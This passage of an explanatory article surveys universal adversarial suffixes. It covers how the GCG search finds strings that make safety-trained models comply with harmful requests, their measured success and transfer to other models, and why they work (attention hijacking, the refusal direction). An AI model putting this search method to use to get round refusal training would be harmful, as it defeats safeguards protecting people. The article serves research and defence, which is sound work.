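# Universal adversarial suffixes: single strings that jailbreak many prompts and models

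## What a universal suffix is and how it is found

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string of text that can be added, unchanged, to the end of many different harmful requests to make a safety-trained language model answer them instead of refusing. The user writes the request in ordinary words, but the string usually looks like gibberish to a human reader, a run of word fragments and stray punctuation. Some strings also work on models other than the one on which an attacker found them. The best-known examples come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), though the idea behind them dates from 2019.

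A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, word pieces and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. A chatbot produces its reply this way, by continuing a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's message (the only part the user controls) and a marker where the reply should start.

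A language model trained only on internet text can produce a good deal of dangerous material. Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations and human ratings, until it will probably refuse harmful requests, but it keeps the underlying ability to fulfill them. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply anyway. People write most jailbreaks by hand, as role-plays or invented scenarios, which takes effort, and a company can often patch them once they circulate. Adversarial suffixes, by contrast, are generated by an automated search. On their project page, Zou and colleagues point out that such a search can produce a virtually unlimited number of these strings, so attackers would still have others to use if the published ones were blocked.

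A universal suffix works on many requests, including ones not used in the search that found it. A suffix found by searching on a single request may not work on any other. Transfer is a separate property, and a suffix has it if it works on a model not used in the search. A suffix can be universal without transferring if it works on hundreds of requests to the model it was found on but fails on other models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its terminology for attacks on AI systems.

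The distinction between single-request and universal strings is less clear in practice than in the definitions. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes, each for one request, and found that most also worked on other requests, succeeding on at least 2% of the instructions they tried. That is a low threshold, but the search still seems to produce some universality even when it targets a single request.

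An attacker with white-box access can see a model's internal values and compute with them, which anyone can do if the developer has published the model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the replies. The attack success rate is the share of tested requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer.

### Triggers, 2019

Wallace, Feng and colleagues published *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* in 2019, before there were chatbots with refusal training to attack. Most of their targets were classifiers, such as a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted to find a trigger, a string that causes a chosen error when added to any input. Part of their motive was practical, since one person with white-box access and some skill can find a trigger and share it with people who have neither.

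Suppose the aim is to have positive reviews come out as negative. The search needs a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the wanted label a high probability. For an attack on one review, the attacker would look for the words that bring the loss on that review as low as possible. Wallace and colleagues looked for the words that bring down the average over all of them:

minimize over t: E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

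Here x is an input from the dataset, "t; x" is the trigger followed by that input, f is the model, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs. In practice, the search averaged over one batch at a time.

Finding the minimum is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel in a photograph slightly darker and watch what happens, but no token lies one percent of the way from "film" to "table". Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers. The gradient, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number moved a little. From it one can estimate what a swap would do. If the present token has embedding e and the candidate has embedding e′, then

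change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

One forward and backward pass through the model gives the gradient. Scoring each candidate then only requires multiplying two short lists of numbers, so scoring the entire vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once more.

The estimate is linear, so it is reliable only for small changes and can be badly wrong when a whole word is replaced. Wallace and colleagues therefore used it to shortlist words for each position in the trigger, then ran the shortlisted words through the model and kept those with the lowest actual loss. They started with a placeholder trigger, the word "the" repeated several times, and made repeated passes through its positions from left to right.

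For the film reviews, the search excluded words that carry sentiment, since putting "dreadful" in front of a review would prove little. It found three words with no obvious bearing on quality. Adding them to the start of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

The result was starker on SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut three models' accuracy on the entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less. The search had used only two of these models, so the trigger had transferred to the third.

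GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, produces text instead of assigning labels, so Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a trigger that made similar text probable. Using the 117-million-parameter version, they found a six-token trigger that led to explicitly racist output in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked in 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used in the search. The search worked about as well when they left out users' inputs entirely. But nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so these results left open whether the approach would work on a model whose developers had tried to prevent such output.

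### The 2023 search

Zou and colleagues report that earlier attempts at automatic search had failed to break safety-trained chat models reliably, even with white-box access. They credit the success of their own method to its combination of parts that others had already tried.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so a model that has opened this way will often go on to comply. The target includes the restatement because a search aimed at "Sure" alone could settle on a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, which would produce "Sure" but nothing harmful. They didn't target a specific harmful text because a request has many possible answers, and the model might never produce the one the attacker wrote down.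 A specific text also wouldn't work for a universal suffix, since each request has its own answer.

The loss then takes a simple form:

L(suffix) = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the opening the attacker wants.

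To lower this loss they used a procedure called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It builds most directly on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues to find out what language models know. AutoPrompt searches for extra tokens that help a model do a task it was never specifically trained for. It works on one position in the trigger at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, measures the actual effect of each, and keeps the best.

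GCG shortlists replacement tokens for every position in the suffix at once. In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each position had 256 candidates, giving 5,120 possible swaps. In each of 500 rounds, the program drew about 500 of these swaps at random, ran the model to compute the exact loss for each, and made the best one. It then computed new gradients for the next round. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of such a suffix, so each round tested fewer than one in a thousand of them. GCG uses the gradient to choose the shortlist so that this small sample will contain good swaps. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best swap it finds in each round without looking ahead, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best possible string.

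In the comparison, AutoPrompt and GCG got the same number of tests per round. AutoPrompt used all of them on one position chosen in advance, while GCG spread them over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change and were surprised at how much it mattered.

### From one request to many

The method described so far finds a suffix for one request. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues placed the same suffix after each of several requests and added up the losses. They also added up the gradients, after scaling them so that no request could dominate the shortlist of swaps. They then judged each swap by its total loss across all the requests.

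An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The current suffix has losses of 2.0 and 3.0 on two requests, and there are two candidate swaps.

| | Loss on request 1 | Loss on request 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| After swap A | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| After swap B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Swap A is far better for the first request. It cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, which, with natural logarithms, raises the probability of the compliant opening from about 14% to about 61%. But it lowers the probability for the second request from 5% to 2%. Swap B raises the two probabilities to about 20% and 11%. A search on the first request alone would have chosen A, but the search on both chooses B because its total loss is lower. Adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favors strings that make all the compliant openings likely together.

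The program starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all those it already has. Zou and colleagues report that this gives better results than starting with the full set. In the toy example, the program might well choose A in its early rounds and have to replace it once the second request is added.

If two models share a vocabulary, the program can also sum their losses and look for a string that works on both. Zou and colleagues used this method to make the suffixes that later worked on some commercial chatbots.

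### What the first tests found

For its basic test of universality, "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" searched for one suffix on 25 harmful behaviors (the paper's term for harmful requests) and then tried it on 100 others not used in the search. It ran this test separately on two open models with about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has stronger safety training. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new behaviors on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

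AutoPrompt, with the new target and the same summing over requests, also reached 98% on Vicuna, so almost any competent search evidently works on that model. The case for GCG over AutoPrompt depends on Llama 2, where AutoPrompt reached only 35%. Two other methods, which search in a continuous space and convert the result back to tokens, reached at most 6% on either model.

The evidence for universality is that success rates were only a few percentage points lower on unseen requests than on the 25 behaviors used in the search, where they were 100% for Vicuna and 88% for Llama 2. All the behaviors came from AdvBench, a benchmark the same researchers had built around a limited set of themes, so the unseen requests were not very different from the ones used in the search.

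On Llama 2, strings tailored to a single request surprisingly did worse than a shared one. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 behaviors, they succeeded on 56%.

Later researchers have had trouble matching the original success rates on Llama 2. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, repeated the universal search with 25 requests and got 23% on a test set of 30 requests and 39% on another of 100. The 30 were drawn at random, but more than half of the 100 had already resisted an earlier attack, so that set was harder than a random one. Tailored suffixes did about as well as universal ones on the 30, at 20%. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on this model of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The 88% is the original figure for behaviors used in the search, so it slightly overstates the method's success. The rest of the spread probably has several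 causes. GCG makes random choices, so two runs can produce very different strings. Researchers also define success differently. Zou and colleagues accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, whereas Liao and Sun required both a keyword check and a trained classifier to flag the reply.

A more basic problem is that the search measures the probability of a compliant opening, not the harmfulness of the full response. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, note that a model can write the compliant opening and then refuse in the next sentence. Liao and Sun found that the loss over the whole opening can be low even when its first token is improbable, in which case the model starts with something like "Sorry" and keeps refusing. The string with the lowest loss is therefore not reliably the best one found. When Liao and Sun went back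 through the strings from their universal run, they found that for 83% of the 30 requests, at least one string had worked. Reports of high success rates do not always distinguish this measure from the success rate of a single string.

The 84% is best read as the result of one good run under a lenient count. Even in the lower reruns, a single string made the model comply with a fifth or more of unseen requests that its developers had trained it to refuse.

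### Later methods

Most later work keeps the scheme but changes a part of it, such as the target, the starting string or where the string goes (a variation listed in *Breadth Beats Depth*, 2026). Some methods don't use gradients. Others replace the search with a generator, a model that learns from strings found by earlier searches and then produces new ones almost instantly.

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates close to 100% on four open models. Nurlanov and colleagues reached 90.2% on Llama 2 without gradients, against 43.9% for GCG, but their method could try up to twenty strings per request. With one string each and equal compute, their basic search and GCG had similar success rates, 42% and 45%, so the gradient seems more convenient than necessary. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote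 new search algorithms, mostly by recombining old ones. The best one got 80% of unseen harmful queries past an OpenAI safety filter, compared with 48% for the best of 33 earlier methods.

Liao and Sun built the first of the generators, which writes 200 suffixes for a given request in about four seconds. The newest generator, described in *SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026), does not use the request. It writes 100 strings in 0.04 seconds, and for 96% of requests at least one of the 100 worked on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With a single string per request, the rate was 5%.

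## How well one suffix works on other requests and models

The gap between 96% and 5% for SALSA comes entirely from how many strings are allowed per request. Some of the disagreement about how well suffixes transfer to other requests and models has the same cause.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker has three suffixes and ten requests. Suffix A works on requests 1 to 4, suffix B on requests 4 to 7, and suffix C on requests 7, 8, 9 and 1. Each suffix has a success rate of 40%, but together they cover nine of the ten requests, so an attacker who tries all three on every request succeeds on 90% of them. Only the 40% rate measures how well a single suffix works. Adding suffixes can raise the combined rate even if none of the new ones works on more than four requests.

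The 90% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an answer is useful. The 40% figure is a better guide to what one string could do if someone posted it online and others copied it.

### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues tested how well three suffixes transfer to new behaviors and models. They found two of the suffixes using Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another family of open chat models. Each search used 25 behaviors. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new behaviors with five commercial models of the time: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's PaLM-2. The table gives the percentage of behaviors on which each model complied.

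| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one long suffix | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
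| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 counts success by any of four strings, though people often quote it as the result for one suffix. The fourth row is the cleanest measure of a single short suffix's effect, which is large on GPT-3.5 and more modest on GPT-4. GPT-4 already complied with 8% of the bare requests, and with 13% when the user asked it to start with "Sure, here's".

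The joined suffix is also a single string, so the best one-string result on GPT-3.5 is 79.6%. But it did worse than the short suffix on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification. On PaLM-2, its success rate was less than half that of the short suffix.

For the PaLM-2 column, Zou and colleagues used random sampling, so the same input could produce different replies, and they counted a success if any of eight replies was harmful. The rate for a single reply must therefore be between about 5% and 36%. It would be 36% if the model always complied with some requests and never with the others. If every request had the same chance of a harmful reply, the rate would be about 5.4%, since 1 − (1 − 0.054)⁸ ≈ 0.36.

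The models used to find a suffix can greatly affect how well it works on another model. On Claude 1, the better suffix found using only Vicuna worked on 2.6% of behaviors, while the one found using both Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 37.6%. Claude 2 resisted nearly all the attacks. Zou and colleagues show it giving a harmful answer, but only after they had engaged it in a word game that substituted terms in the request, so the suffix alone didn't produce that answer.

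A longer search did not always produce a suffix that transferred better. In the four-model search, success on the commercial models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 rounds, while the loss was falling quickly, then began to decline as the loss flattened out. Zou and colleagues suspect that the later swaps overfit to peculiarities of the source models that other models don't share. For the tests in the table, they used the string with the lowest loss from each run, which was probably not the one that transferred best, so the table may understate what their method could do.

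### A test on thirteen open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) is the main challenge to these results. "Universal" in the title means that a trigger transfers to all models. The paper was later renamed *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

Meade and colleagues ran the GCG search on three sets of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicuna sizes, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They made three suffixes for each set and tried them on 13 open models. They reported the average success rate over the three suffixes, minus the rate without any suffix. They used a classifier called Llama Guard to label replies as harmful or not. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier.

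Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization, in which developers train a model on judgments about which of its answers are better. The average gain from the suffixes was zero on three of these six (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B). The suffixes transferred somewhat to Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B, two open models without this training.

Meade and colleagues also searched for suffixes on the six preference-trained models, individually and in three pairs, because suffixes from more resistant models might transfer better. None of these nine sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size.

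Transfer is weak partly because the search sometimes fails to find a suffix that works on the source model, which leaves little effect to transfer. The three suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two had no effect, even after up to 24 hours of searching.

The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues listed Llama 2 among the models their suffixes affected, but for open models they plotted the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues took the average. Meade and colleagues also "do not claim non-existence" of strings that transfer to preference-trained models. They argue that GCG doesn't find such strings reliably, meaning in most runs, and that the strings it does find don't work on most other models. With three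 runs per set, they could easily have missed an occasional string that transfers well.

### Requests of other kinds

In the same experiments, the suffixes generalized much better to other requests than to other models. AdvBench is repetitive (25 of its instructions contain the word "bomb"), so Meade and colleagues also tested their suffixes on four other benchmarks, which include hate speech and controversial subjects such as vaccination.

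On four models whose developers had taught them to refuse using only examples, the suffixes worked better on unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used to find them. They worked almost equally well on three of the other benchmarks and noticeably less well on the fourth, a set of questions from an Anthropic dataset. The requests were all of similar length, so the suffixes may lose their effect after long ones. These models were also easy to attack, and a suffix that barely works on the model it was developed on can't be very universal.

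Universal suffixes also exist for a model that isn't a chatbot. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing text. One suffix per dataset reversed Jev's correct decisions on 114 of 264 unseen documents, compared with none when no suffix was added.

### HarmBench

By early 2024, researchers were testing attacks in at least nine different ways, so success rates were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a common test and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models.

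HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors. Of these, 200 are plain requests similar to those in AdvBench, 100 refer to an accompanying passage of text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 involve images. The HarmBench paper counts only 58 distinct behaviors among AdvBench's 500.

In HarmBench, every model writes up to 512 tokens in reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply could change the success rate by up to 30% under the older method, which checked replies for refusal phrases. They replaced that check with a version of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to recognize harmful replies. It agreed with human judges 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the AdvBench check. A clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a success even if the result contains errors, which separates a model's competence from its willingness to comply. Copyright requests are an exception, since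 the protected text itself must appear. HarmBench also averages results over an attack's strings instead of counting a success when any one of them works.

Three of the 18 methods are versions of GCG:

- **GCG** searches for a separate suffix for each behavior on the model under attack. One such search took about 20 minutes on a high-end processor even for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is much of the practical appeal of a string that serves many requests.
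- **GCG-M** searches for one suffix across many behaviors, still on the model under attack. Comparing it with GCG shows what the attacker loses by sharing a string.
- **GCG-T** searches across many behaviors and four models at once: Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its scores on those four models do not measure transfer, because the search used them. Its scores on all other models do.

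The table gives success rates in percent on the 200 plain requests. Mazeika and colleagues ran only GCG-T on the commercial models because the other two versions need white-box access.

| Model | Used in GCG-T search | No attack | GCG | GCG-M | GCG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | yes | 21.5 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | yes | 13.5 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 0.0 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
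| Llama 2 13B | yes | 0.5 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 0.0 | 36.0 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 14B | no | 9.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 46.0 | 88.0 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | no | 16.5 | – | – | 45.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | no | 10.0 | – | – | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | no | 7.0 | – | – | 21.0 |
| Claude 1 | no | 1.5 | – | – | 11.0 |
| Claude 2 | no | 0.0 | – | – | 1.2 |
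| Gemini Pro | no | 11.5 | – | – | 15.6 |

Using one suffix for every request barely lowers the attack's success rate on Vicuna. On Llama 2 it lowers the rate much more, from 36.0% to 5.5% for the largest model. A shared suffix succeeds 20.0% of the time on Llama 2 7B, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported and close to the 23% that Liao and Sun got on their random test set.

The most surprising result is on Llama 2 70B, where GCG-T did better than GCG-M, although GCG-M searched on that model directly and GCG-T never used it. Meade and colleagues looked for such transfer within the Llama 2 family, between the two smaller sizes, and didn't find it. The source models may explain why it appeared here. The Vicuna versions in HarmBench are modified Llama 2 models, so GCG-T searched on four closely related models at once. Even so, GCG-T's suffixes failed on about 85% of requests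 to the 70B model.

Among the commercial models, the suffixes raised the success rate most on GPT-3.5, by 29 percentage points. The rise was 14 points on GPT-4 Turbo, nearly 10 on Claude 1, and about 4 or less on the other three. The Claude and Gemini scores are for the models and the companies' filters together, because Mazeika and colleagues couldn't turn the filters off.

They also found large differences in resistance between model families but no link between size and resistance within families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so training evidently matters more than size. Apart from a model they had trained specifically against GCG, the Llama 2 models were the hardest for GCG to break.

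### Models from 2025 and later

In most tests, GCG suffixes transfer poorly to newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two scores for each attack, "once" and "max_q". The second presumably counts success within a limit on queries. GCG scored 98% and 99% on the older GPT-3.5, 13% and 15% on GPT-4o, and 1% and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The two scores are close for GCG, but they can differ widely for other attacks, one of which scored 12% on "once" and 44% on "max_q" against Claude Sonnet 4.

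*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers the related use of suffixes in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. The researchers searched for suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept only cases in which the attack had some success on that model. Fewer than 2% of attempts then succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, for universal suffixes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

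Within the Qwen family, universal suffixes seem to transfer better than suffixes made for a single task. The single-task suffixes succeeded 61.3% of the time on the source model but only 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, while the universal ones succeeded 47.5% and 36.0% of the time. The single-task suffixes appear to overfit, as Zou and colleagues suspected, since a string that has to work on many tasks can't rely as much on the details of one. The drop outside the family also agrees with *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025), which found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when the two models are more similar and when it is stronger on the first.

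Universal attacks that use an image instead of a suffix have done no better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), with such an image, the rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers attribute this to these models being much larger than the one they used to make the image.

*SlotGCG* (2026), by contrast, reports strong transfer from Vicuna 7B to several commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 388 behaviors from the 2023 tests. However, its method spreads the tokens over several positions in the request, so its strings are not plain suffixes.

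Matt Fredrikson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, discusses jailbreaks that moved from small open models "straight to frontier systems" in CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), according to the episode's description. The description includes no study, date or type of jailbreak. Fredrikson may well mean the 2023 suffixes, so the remark isn't evidence that suffixes transfer to current models.

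Other kinds of attack do transfer to leading models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, jailbreaks generated by a small open model with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 53% of harmful goals with GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. Organizations that test leading models now often measure how much effort an attacker needs, whatever the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every frontier model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the time needed to break some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

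## Why one string can work on many requests

The oldest explanation for universal strings concerns the training data. If a word goes with one label much more often than chance would predict, a model can learn to react to that word whatever else the input contains. Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "nobody" had made models stop recognizing entailment. For every word in the second sentences, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

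PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The score is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. "Nobody" had the highest score of any word for "contradiction", the label that the trigger produced. All ten of the listed contradiction triggers ranked in the top 3% of words. The link was weaker for the other two labels, where a few triggers, such as "conspicuous" and "adoptive", ranked in the bottom third.

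Wallace and colleagues also used this explanation to find triggers without a search. They took words with very high scores for contradiction and put them in front of the second sentence. The word "tv" alone cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. Triggers rarely made a model answer "entailment", which the data may also explain. Models seem to treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of entailment, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every pair.

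The explanation only partly holds for SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. Each trigger contained an answer chosen in advance, such as "new york" for questions starting with "where", and the search chose the words around it. Some of those words fit the explanation, such as "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to "why" questions. But the trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never appears near the answers to those questions. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers from words with high association scores. The best one for "where" questions succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the answer alone and over 40% for the triggers from the search.

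More of the triggers' success evidently comes from the models' broader tendency to select text of the right type, such as a place for "where", which the trigger supplies. When each question was cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions.

This kind of analysis is hard to repeat for chat models because they have no short list of labels to count words against. Most research on adversarial suffixes has instead looked at what the suffixes do inside the model.

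### Suffixes made for a single request

A search over many requests can be expected to find a somewhat universal suffix, but a search on one request often finds one too, which is harder to explain. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that these suffixes are "inherently prompt-universal and transferable", even when the search uses one request and one model. They describe an earlier belief that such suffixes are specific to the request used to find them.

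*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, shows that suffixes vary widely in universality, measured as their success rate on 741 harmful instructions. On Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, the strongest suffixes made for a single request worked on 20% to 60% of the instructions. In a later comparison, the average success rate was 35% on a small Qwen2.5 model, 11% on Gemma2-2B and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

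They also ran the multi-request search on the same ten requests, which takes about as much computation as ten separate searches. On Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 34% and 38% of the single-request suffixes beat the suffix from the multi-request search, but none did on Gemma. Adding up losses across requests can therefore help, but a search on a single request can also produce a universal suffix.

### Attention hijacking

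A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Only attention moves information from one token's position to another. It consists of many units called heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens and collects information from them in proportion to those weights.

A few fixed template tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the last template token, so the information that reaches these tokens can decide whether the model starts by complying or refusing.

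Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes work through the template tokens. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B from 300 searches, including strings from intermediate steps. They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks that used these suffixes and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in every layer. This consistently made the attacks fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the start of the reply, stopped them only occasionally.

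Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether blocking this path stops attacks only by preventing the model from writing "Sure", without which the rest of the answer doesn't follow. They wrote the compliant opening into the reply themselves and blocked the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Adding a suffix also made jailbreaks more likely when the opening was already in place, so the suffixes do more than produce the opening they were optimized for.

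The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attempts at the same request, one successful and one failed. In each failed attempt, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful one. The model then complied in most cases, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. Also replacing the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the compliance rate only slightly.

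To measure how much a suffix contributes at this point, they defined a dominance score. In any layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. If Y is the whole sum and y is the part that comes from the suffix, then

dominance = (y · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), and the scores are 14/20 = 0.7 for the suffix, 0.1 for the request and 0.2 for the rest. The scores always add up to 1, although a single score can be negative if its contribution points against the total.

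GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output and the harmful request for almost none, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

They then averaged each suffix's dominance over a set of harmful requests and compared the result with its universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). It was weaker or absent in the first and last layers. On Qwen2.5, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62. The relationship also held when they used only prompts that the model had refused, so strong hijacking isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

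A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Its square is 0.30, so differences in hijacking account for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranking. Some of the suffixes may come from the same search, in which case the interval probably understates the uncertainty. The most universal suffixes all had very high hijacking scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a suffix is very universal.

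Hijacking would explain why one suffix works on many requests. If the suffix has far more influence than the request at the point where the model starts its reply, changing the request should have little effect on how the reply starts. The model can presumably still give a relevant answer because it can draw on the request directly as it writes the rest.

### The refusal direction

Other research looks at the activations that attention helps to produce. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. They calculated it at several layers and template tokens and kept the version that best controlled refusal.

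Erasing this direction from a model's activations made the model answer most harmful requests. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests made the model refuse them. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction affects refusal, although Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

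Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the direction to study which suffixes work on which requests. For each of four models (Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

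Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ the activation after the suffix is added. Ball and colleagues define three measures:

- **Refusal connectivity** = a · r. It is high if the request by itself strongly activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** = a · r − a′ · r. It is high if the suffix moves the activation a long way against that direction.
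- **Orthogonal shift** = the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r. It captures changes that have nothing to do with the refusal direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let r = (1, 0), a = (5, 1) and a′ = (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5. The suffix lowers the first number from 5 to 2, a push of 3, and raises the second from 1 to 5, an orthogonal shift of 4.

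Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each measure when the others are at their average values. The regression also allows for some requests being easier, and some suffixes stronger, for reasons the measures don't capture. A positive coefficient means success becomes more likely as the measure increases.

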